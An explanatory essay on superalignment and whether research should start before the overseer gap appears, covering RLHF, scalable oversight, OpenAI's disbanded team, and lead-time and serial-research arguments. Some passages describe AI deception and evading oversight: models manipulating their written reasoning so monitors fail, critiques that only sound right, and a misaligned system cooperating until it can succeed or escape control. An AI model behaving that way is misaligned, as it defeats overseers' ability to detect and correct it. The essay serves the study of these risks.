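# Research lead times and the urgency of superalignment when the overseer gap opens gradually

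## The supervision problem and why the speed of AI progress seemed to settle its urgency

Superalignment is the problem of getting AI systems that are much more capable than humans to do what people intend. It extends the older problem of alignment, which concerns AI systems of any ability, to systems whose work human supervisors can no longer fully check. The word became widely known in July 2023, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave the name to a new research team. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company's announcement, argued that existing ways of training models would stop working before AI reached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. People disagree about how urgent this makes the research, and for some the answer depends mainly on whether AI could overtake its supervisors suddenly.

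### Training on human judgement

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This makes it fluent without making it helpful or honest, so developers add another stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers and say which are better. The developer uses these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would score an answer. The language model then produces many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

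The reward model learns what the raters approve of. Their approval is close enough to quality if they can tell good work from bad. If they cannot, the flaws they overlook do not lower the model's reward, so training does not select against them. Features that impress raters without improving the work, such as a confident tone, raise the reward, and further training produces more of them.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) interviewed Leike just after he became co-leader of OpenAI's new team. Leike expected RLHF to fail for advanced systems because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. The volume of work adds to the difficulty. If AI systems did as much research as millions of people, nobody could read all of it, and readers would miss important errors in the part they did read.

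Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In Leike's simplest example, one model writes code, a second model, called a critique model, criticises it, and a person reads both. People are bad at finding bugs unaided, but once the critique points to a particular line, they can often confirm that it is wrong. The method relies on evaluation being easier than generation, just as a researcher can recognise a good paper without being able to write it. Recursive reward modelling, a more ambitious proposal, repeats this step. A person with an AI assistant supervises a stronger system, which can then help with harder judgements.

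Researchers can measure whether such help works. Leike described a randomised trial in which they plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a sound answer, then show one version to a person who has to say whether anything is wrong. Comparing people's performance with and without the assistant shows how much the assistant helps. Researchers can also train a model to tell the flawed version from the sound one, then compare its accuracy with how often the flaw appears in its critiques. A large difference is a bad sign because it means the model has information about the flaw that doesn't reach the person.

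Filan objected that a model trained to write critiques people accept could learn to write critiques that merely sound right, and people using it would get better at spotting whatever looks like a problem, whether or not it is one. Leike called the worry valid and wanted to test it, for instance by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight caught it. His team had also found in preliminary experiments that people who could not program did not know how to ask the right questions when they used AI assistance to look for faults in code. AI help seems to build on skills the overseer already has, which makes it less certain how far it can extend oversight.

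### The overseer gap

Suppose a company has an AI system rewrite the software that controls customer logins. The system changes 6,000 lines, which need a human reviewer's approval. The reviewer runs the tests, which pass, reads the few hundred lines that are easy to follow, finds them orderly, and approves the change. The code may well be fine, but the reviewer would also have approved it if one of the unread lines had let an outsider into every account. The approval is therefore no evidence that the code has no such flaw.

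The overseer gap is the difference between what an AI system can do and what its overseers, human or AI-assisted, can reliably judge. In the login example, the system can write 6,000 lines of working software, but the reviewer can reliably judge only a few hundred. A critique model that reliably found dangerous lines would narrow the gap, even if the reviewer learned nothing new about programming. A new version of the system that wrote more intricate code would widen it if the reviewer's tools stayed the same. The gap also varies by task, since the same reviewer could easily check the system's summary of a short meeting.

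### How soon, how fast and how visibly

People often treat three questions about the gap as one: how soon AI overtakes its overseers, how fast the gap then widens, and how visible the widening is.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's summary of his June 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Irving also thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman.

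Takeoff speed is the usual term for how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It is independent of when AI reaches human level. AI might reach that level in 2045 and far surpass it within a month, or reach it next year and take fifteen years to go far beyond it. In 2023 Leike told Filan that a fast takeoff was "reasonably likely" and that OpenAI should prepare for one. He compared such a takeoff to the progress of game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which improved a great deal from week to week. OpenAI had written that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe.

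How fast the overseer gap widens depends on both takeoff speed and how quickly oversight improves. The gap would stay the same even during fast progress if critique models and similar tools kept pace with the systems under review, but it would widen even during slow progress if those tools didn't improve.

Here, a gradual opening of the gap takes years and has visible intermediate stages, while an abrupt opening is a jump with little or no visible stage before the gap matters. Visibility is easy to overlook because people expect to notice slow change. In the login example, the share of the code that the reviewer understands could fall from nine tenths to one tenth over five years while the code kept passing its tests and the reviewer kept approving it. The company's records would look the same throughout. The gap would widen at the pace of a gradual opening, but without the warning signs.

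Some evidence suggests that AI models are becoming harder to assess and monitor. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports that it is increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable AI is as it passes humans in more respects. Current training methods add to the problem because they generally improve easily measured skills faster than skills that are hard to quantify. OpenAI's main method for checking how its models behave in unfamiliar situations has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki writes that the company's evaluations show its ability to rely on this method "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, some of which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their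 own reasoning and can do more without writing any down. The essay gives no figures, so the size of the decline is unclear, but OpenAI had little to gain by reporting that its preferred safety tool was weakening. Pachocki does not regard the problem as insurmountable and describes work on monitors that also read a model's internal activity.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist at the time. The goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, to be spent over the four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips.

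The team wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that could do most of the work of a human in the field, and have it work out how to align stronger systems. It preferred this to solving the whole problem by hand partly because it would save time. To make that first system trustworthy, the team would need a training method that still worked where people could not judge the results, a search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and a trial of the entire process on models it had deliberately misaligned.

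Leike gave Filan a rough schedule. By mid-2025 the team should have a good idea of which techniques could align the automated researcher, and by mid-2026 it should have mostly finished building the researcher, leaving the last year to use it. Leike said OpenAI picked four years because the goal was ambitious but conceivable, and because the results would still be useful if AI progress turned out to be very fast. If the team missed the target, it would have to tell the public.

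The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI's leadership had routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budgets. Most of these people said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff pressure brought Altman back. One said the shortage had existed from the start. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source the lack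 of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine, but people speaking under their own names support the main point. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate in September that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Saunders doubted the company would be ready in time and thought the whole industry had the same incentive to put rapid development first.

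OpenAI disputes that it broke its word. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) quotes a letter in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, says the company will continue to uphold its promise of 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years". The original wording was narrower and dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, although OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute when it announced the promise in 2023. The promise also didn't specify how much computing power OpenAI would provide each year. One of Kahn's sources pointed out that OpenAI could provide 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. On that reading, nobody can show before mid-2027 that the company has broken the promise, but a team could not use most of the computing power for experiments it needed to run in the first year.

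Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike with a different emphasis, on close feedback and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more work on models under development and less on theoretical methods for making later ones safe. This approach depends on problems with later models showing up early enough in the ones under development.

### The target in late 2026

As of December 2026, about seven months of the four years remain. Under Leike's schedule, the automated alignment researcher should have been mostly complete by the summer. In September, Pachocki still listed building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, among the things OpenAI had yet to do. He judged GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest model, to be significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree"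 to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

Two days after that essay, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, publicly agreed about the danger. In a statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

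Hubinger added that the risk from present models is low. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves with less and less human involvement. Singh noted in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, an explainer published that week, that AI could not yet do this without people. In an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger similarly described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" and said the difficulty lies with later ones.

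These are expert opinions, and Hubinger's statement gives no calculation for his personal estimate of 10%. But Hubinger and Pachocki work for competing companies, both know unpublished results, and both say the problem the 2023 team set out to solve is still open. Neither says that current models are already beyond control.

### The case for waiting

People may reasonably put off an unsolved problem that is not yet dangerous, and Leike's remarks in 2023 show how the speed of progress affects that decision. He told Filan that if AI advanced slowly, the team might not have a model good enough to help with alignment research by 2027, but it would also have more time, "because the problem isn't as urgent". He was talking about AI that arrives late, but one could easily extend his reasoning to AI that arrives soon and then pulls ahead of its overseers slowly.

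According to this reasoning, if the overseer gap opened abruptly, the methods for dealing with it would have to exist already, since nobody could invent and test them in the few weeks between the first sign of trouble and serious harm. If it opens gradually, systems slightly beyond their overseers will come first, and their failures will be small enough to recover from and plain enough to study. Researchers can then work on real failures, with better models to experiment on, and improve oversight step by step as the gap grows. The work can therefore wait until the gap begins to show.

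## The lead-time argument, premise by premise

The case for waiting depends on there being enough time left to act once the overseer gap begins to show. A gradual opening makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If researchers start a six-year programme five years before anyone needs the results, they will finish late, however smoothly the gap widens in the meantime. The lead-time argument develops this point from four premises:

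1. Adequate methods for overseeing AI systems much more capable than people do not yet exist.
2. Producing them will take a long time, or a time that nobody knows.
3. They have to be ready by the deadline, which is the date at which the overseer gap exceeds what the oversight methods then in use can handle.
4. The warning may come less than one lead time before the deadline.

If all four are true, waiting for the warning is unsafe even if the gap opens gradually.

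The lead time is the calendar time from the start of research on an oversight method until developers have tested it and put it to use, including the time it takes to persuade companies to adopt it. The warning is the first evidence of the gap clear enough to make those who were waiting begin work. A gap can be open for years before the warning comes, as in the login example, where nobody measured how much of the code the reviewer still understood.

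Few people dispute that adequate methods are missing, and Hubinger and Pachocki both say so. The claim that the methods must be ready by the deadline needs more defence. It holds if a system that its overseers can no longer judge might do irreversible harm. If a company could run such a system for a year, discover the problem and repair the damage, a late method would be harmful but not disastrous. Companies could also put off the deadline by keeping AI away from work that people can't check, but they would lose much of these systems' value.

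### When waiting is safe

People who start at the warning finish one lead time later. They are in time only if the interval between the warning and the deadline is at least that long:

deadline − warning ≥ lead time

Suppose the deadline is eight years from now, and a gradually opening gap becomes visible three years from now. That leaves five years. Nobody knows the lead time, but suppose it is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 12 years.

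| Lead time | If work starts now | If work starts in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Ready in year 3, in time | Ready in year 6, in time |
| 6 years | Ready in year 6, in time | Ready in year 9, one year late |
| 12 years | Ready in year 12, four years late | Ready in year 15, seven years late |

Starting now succeeds with probability 2/3, and starting in year 3 succeeds with probability 1/3.

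The six-year lead time accounts for the whole difference. Starting now raises the chance of meeting the deadline by the probability that the research takes longer than the time from the warning to the deadline, but no longer than the time from today to the deadline. Here that means more than five years and at most eight. Someone who is sure that the research takes less than five years can safely wait. If it takes more than eight, even starting now would miss the deadline, although it would still shorten the period without adequate oversight from seven years to four. The argument is therefore strongest for people who are unsure how long the research will take but think five to eight years quite likely.

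In practice the deadline is uncertain too. If it were equally likely to fall in year 5 or year 11, with the warning still in year 3, starting now would succeed with probability 1/2 and waiting with probability 1/3. The gain would be half as large and would come entirely from the year-5 case, because with a deadline in year 11 both courses succeed with probability 2/3.

These calculations assume that the lead time doesn't depend on the start date. If better models cut the six-year programme to five years for people who start in year 3, those people would finish in year 8 and waiting would cause no delay.

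The case for waiting relies on researchers improving oversight in steps as the gap grows. The inequality applies to each step, so this approach helps only if each one takes less time than the warning allows. Suppose a critique model works for current systems, and two years pass between the first clear sign that it is failing and the point at which its failures become dangerous. If researchers need eighteen months to replace it, they will be in time, but if they need three years, there will be a year without adequate oversight. The systems will keep improving during that year, so the replacement may be out of date when it arrives.

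### Byrnes's three reasons for starting now

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and neuroscience, has made one of the fullest cases for starting early. He is writing about "brain-like AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason and act about as flexibly as a capable adult) that would use learning algorithms similar to those in the human brain. Byrnes does not think today's language models are AGI, and he expects brain-like systems to be much more ruthless and competent, so his views on timing don't automatically apply to the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

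He begins by conceding that a lot of safety work will have to wait until people know more about the design of AGI. He claims only that some useful work is possible already, and that researchers should do it now, even if AGI is decades away.

One reason to start alignment research early is that early findings can influence which kind of AI people build. There is probably more than one way to make AGI, and researchers are already choosing between them, mostly according to what will bring them a job, a profit or a good publication. If one approach is too dangerous to fix, it is better to find out before thousands of people have built their careers on it. This reason depends little on how quickly AI later overtakes its overseers, because researchers make these choices long before then.

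Another is that nobody knows how long the safety research will take, or whether the problem has a solution. Byrnes made this point more sharply in 2022, in a reply to Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris had argued that in a slow takeoff, many alignment problems would appear first in weaker systems, and companies would do a lot of work on them for ordinary commercial reasons. Byrnes answered that if takeoff lasts N years and safety research takes N+1 years, the outcome is bad even if N is large. He added that elapsed time matters as well as the total amount of work, so even a lot of effort during takeoff might not be enough.

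The N+1 example proves that slowness alone doesn't make waiting safe. Speed still matters, because a longer takeoff allows time for research with longer lead times. If research starts when takeoff does, a two-year takeoff would be too short for all three lead times in the worked example, a seven-year takeoff would be too short only for the twelve-year programme, and a twelve-year takeoff would be long enough for any of the three.

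Byrnes's remaining reason is that people take a long time to agree. Evolution and plate tectonics each took decades to win general acceptance despite good evidence. A sound argument that some design is unsafe will not protect anyone until the people building AI act on it. If compliance is voluntary, they have to believe the argument. If it is compulsory, politicians have to believe it too, and Byrnes thinks the builders would still need convincing because no government could enforce the rules perfectly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes political institutions as slow compared with AI. He notes that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello.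 Adoption is part of the lead time, so slow institutions can add years to it after the scientists have finished.

The points about unknown research time and slow agreement apply to language models as much as to brain-like AGI, since neither depends on how the AI works. The point about choosing a design applies less well, because companies have already built a huge industry around language models, which would make it hard to switch if another design turned out to be safer. They still have smaller choices to make, such as whether to keep a model's written reasoning readable, which matters a lot if their main monitoring method depends on it.

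### Russell's aliens and asteroid

Byrnes borrows an analogy from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the version that Time recounts from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, aliens email humanity to warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 newspaper article by the physicist Stephen Hawking, Russell and two others, has an earlier version in which humanity tells the aliens to call when they get here and promises to leave the lights on. Byrnes adds that people can see the ships through telescopes, a little closer every year. Ignoring the aliens still seems foolish when their approach is gradual and visible.

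Stuart Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* argues that the right time to start worrying about a serious problem depends on both when it will occur and how long it will take to prepare and implement a solution. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* applies similar reasoning to a survey in which most experts expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away, arguing that a catastrophe that distant can still deserve attention.

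The analogies show why a distant date doesn't settle when to start, but they leave out what advocates of waiting dispute. In both stories the warning has already come, because the aliens have announced their visit and the astronomers have calculated the asteroid's orbit. People who want to wait for clearer signs of the overseer gap don't think there has been such a clear warning yet. People could also delay AI by agreeing to build it more slowly, but they have no such control over when an asteroid arrives.

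### George's view that people will adapt

Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher who also expects AGI to come from brain-like algorithms, takes a more relaxed view. Daniel Faggella interviewed him in May 2024 for the podcast episode *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*. According to Byrnes, George said several times that if AI causes problems during its gradual development, people will notice them and adapt. George does not reject all early work. In an article about the promise of human-level AI, George (2016) mentions contributing to an open letter and a research document on topics ranging from legal frameworks for self-driving cars to verification algorithms.

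This is a reasonable expectation about most technology, because early versions are weak, their faults do limited damage, and engineers learn more from real faults than imagined ones. Byrnes calls the idea "not a crazy hypothesis" but gives several reasons why it could fail for AGI.

The warning could come late because few people pay attention to a new kind of algorithm until it works extremely well. Byrnes points to George's own work, which George believes is laying the foundations of AGI but which only a tiny fraction of AI researchers and neuroscientists follow. Byrnes counts the time available to react from when the new systems cause problems that are obvious to everyone to when they can irreversibly escape human control. He guesses that this might be a couple of years and could be no time at all, even if the whole development takes decades.

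Danger can also grow without incidents becoming more frequent. People who plan a coup usually wait until they expect to succeed, so a government doesn't first face a series of gradually stronger attempts. A capable AI system with bad aims could likewise cooperate for as long as that served its aims. Researchers who expected small failures first would see good behaviour and might conclude that the problem was less serious than they had feared.

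Even when small failures appear, people may draw the wrong lesson. In early 2020, as COVID cases rose along a predictable exponential curve, some commentators compared deaths so far with deaths from flu. Byrnes expects people to make a similar mistake with AI, fixing each small fault with a narrow remedy and taking reassurance from the absence of large ones. Some will also be slow to cooperate. The Soviet Union, for example, ratified the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly continued its enormous weapons programme.

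Byrnes uses cancer to illustrate why having real systems to study may not make the research easy. Having plenty of patients to study helps doctors, but cancer remains hard to cure. Similarly, researchers might have dangerous AI systems in the laboratory for years without finding out how to make them safe.

Byrnes admits that he picked his examples to make a point. They show that people can leave an obvious and severe problem unsolved, but not how often this happens. His estimate that there will be very little time to react also assumes that brain-like AGI develops in obscurity and then suddenly outperforms everything else. Language models have had the world's attention for years, and Pachocki has written openly about OpenAI's trouble monitoring them, so neglect is less likely to cause a late warning in their case.

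Concealment is a more likely one, and it doesn't require a scheming machine. Another participant in the 2022 exchange with Shlegeris argued that developers train away the problems customers can see and have little reason to train away the ones they can't. Shlegeris replied that people would notice even slight misalignment, as many researchers had noticed that Facebook's news feed was pursuing clicks in a way users disliked. The other participant thought this example proved the opposite. Facebook changed the feed because users disliked it, but any harm that nobody had connected with the feed would have survived the change. The same thing can happen in training on human judgement, where flaws that raters overlook aren't penalised. Visible faults would then become rarer as the systems improved, and the companies would have less reason to think anything was wrong.

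### Whether every hard problem would become urgent

If not knowing how long a solution will take is a reason to start now, it seems to be a reason to start now on almost every problem. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a version of this objection in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes another version, in which people in 1500 try to figure out how to control the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century.

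Hanson also gave positive reasons for delay. People who wait will know more about the problem and can use the resources they have saved. Useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. Too much public alarm too early could lead people to dismiss the danger when it becomes real. He accepted that a sudden, concentrated leap in AI ability would justify working far ahead, but he thought such a leap unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements. He therefore expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late.

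Hanson's rule for when to build a research field is nevertheless close to the inequality. He told the interviewers that the time it takes to build the field should roughly match the time until people need it. He disagreed with the advocates of early work mainly about the dates. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, with decades of visible progress on the way, so even a twelve-year research programme could wait. AI has since advanced far too quickly for anyone to plan on a century. If Geoffrey Irving is right that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, Hanson's rule would favour starting at once.

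The medieval example still shows that the four premises leave out a condition, which is that early work must be able to help. Scientists announced the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in early 1939. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature only in 1968. If fission was the warning and the first bomb the deadline, people had less than seven years for work that took almost thirty. Waiting for the warning was therefore unsafe, but a scholar in the year 1000 could have done nothing useful to prepare.

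The lead-time argument needs a fifth premise, that work done before the warning will reduce the work left after it. This premise would have been false for a medieval research programme on nuclear weapons, which would have made no progress for more than eight centuries and so would have finished no sooner for starting early. Byrnes supplies the premise when he says that some safety research is already possible. In the worked example, it is part of the assumption that the lead time is the same whenever people start.

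With this premise, the argument doesn't apply to many problems of unknown difficulty. It also doesn't apply to problems where a late solution does little harm. For example, email providers built good spam filters only after spam had become a nuisance, and in the meantime people lost some time deleting messages. The argument still applies to a fairly short list of problems that could do irreversible damage, may give too little warning, and can already be worked on productively. The list would include an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069 and a highly lethal engineered pandemic. The argument implies that such problems are urgent, but few people would consider that an objection to it.

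A weaker form of the objection still holds, because almost any warning can look too late if one assumes a long enough lead time. People who want others to act on the argument therefore need some evidence of how long oversight methods take to develop, beyond the second premise's claim that the time is "unknown".

### What kind of urgency follows

People who call superalignment urgent may mean that some work on it should start now, that it should come before other work, or that AI companies should slow down. The premises, with the added one that useful work can be done early, support only the first claim. Even a small chance that the lead time falls in the critical range is a reason for a few researchers to begin, provided the possible harm is very large and funding them costs little by comparison.

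Whether oversight research should come before other work depends on what else the same people and money could do. In the worked example, an early start by the entire research effort raises the chance of success by a third. One more team would contribute a small part of that increase, and a funder would have to compare it with what the team could do about pandemics, for example. Hanson thought that people who study the future should divide their attention among scenarios roughly by likelihood, with some extra weight for extreme consequences, and that AI risk was already getting too large a share. Shlegeris's point about commercial work also matters. Companies will probably use AI models to help check others whether or not anyone urges them to, so an early researcher can do more good on problems that the companies would neglect.

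Slowing AI development can also satisfy the inequality, but its effect depends on when it happens. Suppose companies pause for a year before the gap becomes visible. The warning moves from year 3 to year 4 and the deadline from year 8 to year 9, which still leaves five years between them. A six-year programme that waits for the warning still finishes a year late. If the companies pause for a year after the warning instead, the interval grows to six years and the programme finishes just in time. For people who start now, a pause at either point adds a year of research time.

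People who accept the premises can still disagree about slowing down, because the premises don't establish whether such a pause is possible, who would enforce it, or what the world would lose by getting the benefits of AI later. Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns, but Byrnes, replying to George, said they were both "basically unenthusiastic" about government regulation of large training runs at that time. Byrnes wanted researchers to learn how to give AGI good motives before they learned how to make it powerful.

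## Why more researchers cannot always replace elapsed time

The lead-time argument counts research in calendar years. One objection is that if research is counted in researcher-years, each equal to one person working for one year, work done today would be a very small share of the total. By one count, about 620 people worked at technical AI safety organisations in 2025. Suppose that AI began to look dangerous five years later and 20,000 more people joined them for another five years. The newcomers would contribute 100,000 researcher-years, compared with about 3,100 from the original group before they arrived. They would also have more money and better models to study.

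This is a good objection if a researcher-year is worth the same no matter when it happens. That is roughly true of parallel work, which people can divide up and do at the same time, but not of serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Twenty people can read a thousand model transcripts much faster than one person can, but they still have to wait for an experiment to finish before they can analyse it.

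### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for alignment theory, made this distinction with a toy model in 2022. He was answering researchers who admitted that their work sped up AI but thought it helped alignment even more.

Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that each take one person five years, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each. The chains can run side by side, but extra people can't shorten them.

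If everyone works efficiently, the time that N people need is whichever is longer, the longest chain or the total work divided by N:

years needed = max(25, 1,000 / N)

Ten people would take 100 years, and twenty would take 50. Forty would take 25 years, with four people on the chains and the other 36 each completing five of the smaller pieces in turn. Four thousand people would also take 25 years.

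If AGI is 26 years away and work on the chains starts today, the research finishes a year before AGI. If faster AI progress brings AGI forward to 24 years from now, the chains finish a year too late, however many people join. This would be true even if that progress also allowed all 900 researcher-years of parallel work to be finished on the first day, because no step in the chains depends on that work.

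The model can also be used to answer the drop-in-the-ocean objection. Suppose four people start the chains now and everyone else waits twenty years. Over the following five years, 180 newcomers do all the parallel work while the original four finish the chains. The work done in the first twenty years is only 8% of the total researcher-years, so the objection is roughly right about its share of the effort. But if the four had waited too, the programme would have finished twenty years later.

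Soares chose 25 years only as an illustration. If the longest chain took five years, 184 people could do all the work in the last five years, and nobody would need to start early. The model shows that a huge late effort can fail, but we need evidence to determine how long real chains are.

### Which alignment work is serial

Soares's clearest example of parallel work is studying how an artificial mind behaves. With good enough tools for looking inside it, many researchers could each examine a different part of its thinking. His clearest example of serial work is theory, especially finding the right concepts for describing minds and what they aim at. He places much current alignment research between the two. As a rule of thumb, he expects work to be more parallel when it is closer to observing present systems, and more serial when it depends more on a good theory.

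Soares draws his evidence from the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, could have happened without one person spending years rethinking the basic ideas. He thinks that whole fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns the techniques, sees what is wrong with the concepts and replaces them. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis, in the study of mathematical proof and in quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, he thinks five years will not be enough and even 25 would be fast.

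These examples show that some insights took a long time, but they don't show how much sooner more people would have reached them. Einstein worked on general relativity for about eight years. The mathematician David Hilbert took up the problem in the summer of 1915 and had nearly the same equations by November. A brilliant latecomer could therefore do the last part quickly, but Hilbert started from concepts that Einstein had spent years finding. Nobody knows whether ten mathematicians of Hilbert's ability, starting in 1907, would have found those concepts sooner.

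More generally, research is likely to be harder to divide than manufacturing. A second identical factory doubles robot production, but a second team that has the same idea as the first adds no new idea. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes this point mainly about AI workers, but it applies to people as well. He adds that experiments have serial depth. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment shorter. Researchers also often need one result before they can design the next test, so even observing models can't be done entirely in parallel.

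In *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a 2023 online discussion, Brendan Long suggested relieving theorists of chores such as cooking and giving them experts to answer their questions. Nathan Helm-Burger proposed a hundred or a thousand small teams, guessing that about 1% would succeed. If their chances were independent, a hundred teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The fastest team might also finish well before the average one. But every team would still have to take the steps in order, and teams that had learned the same mistaken concepts would tend to fail together.

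### How far engineers can buy time

One reader of Soares's argument objected that all his examples are theoretical, and that theory is unusually hard to do in parallel. Engineering is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows. The Manhattan Project simultaneously developed several methods of enriching uranium and a separate approach using plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. A government with less money would have had to try them one after another.

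Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which is now known as Brooks's law. New people need training, and those who can train them are the people already doing the work. A bigger team also has to coordinate more. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for a team of five and 1,225 for a team of fifty.

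In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one, leaving nine person-months of work and two months to do it. Their manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress that month, and the team of five starts the last month with seven person-months left. On these figures, they miss the deadline and finish after about 4.4 months, while the original three would have needed five. Brooks expected the work of dividing the job up again and the extra testing to cancel this gain, which would require them to add three person-months.

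Steve McConnell, a writer on software development, thought this far too pessimistic. In *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999) he called it absurd to assume that newcomers would need a month to learn what three people had done in two months. He also argued that the law applies only near the end of a project, and that late projects are usually much further from the end than their managers believe, so new people have time to become useful. Brooks had already accepted some qualifications in his 1995 retrospective, *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, though he kept the law as a rule of thumb. He described a model by Abdel-Hamid and Madnick in which adding people to a late project always raises its cost but doesn't always delay it. He also described a real project that fell behind, doubled its staff and still met its original date.

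Larger data sets support a milder version of Brooks's claim. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, examined 201 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After adjusting for how much the developers edited one another's code, they found that doubling a team was associated with a 22% to 30% fall in the average member's productivity, so total output would still rise by 40% to 56%. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the analysis with four data-collection tools and found the same negative relationship each time, so the choice of tool doesn't explain it. These are correlations among open-source projects, most of which had no deadline like the one in Brooks's example. They suggest that extra people usually help, but that output grows more slowly than team size.

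Brooks's broader conclusion matters more here than his law. He wrote that the number of months a project needs depends on its sequential constraints, while the most people it can use depends on its number of independent tasks. In Soares's model, likewise, 25-year chains set the minimum time, and there are enough separate tasks to occupy 184 people at once.

McConnell's remedy also supports an early start. He cites NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which advises beginning with a small senior team and adding people once that team has mostly settled the requirements and overall design. For alignment, a few people would work out what a good oversight method must do before thousands join to build one.

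Those early researchers could also train the newcomers. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 and concluded that safety organisations have too few senior people to supervise junior ones. The sample is small, but the shortage is what one would expect from Brooks's example. Brooks also quotes an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of about 30% a year. At that rate, growing tenfold takes almost nine years. A whole field can grow faster than one project by founding separate teams, but each new team needs someone who knows what it should work on.

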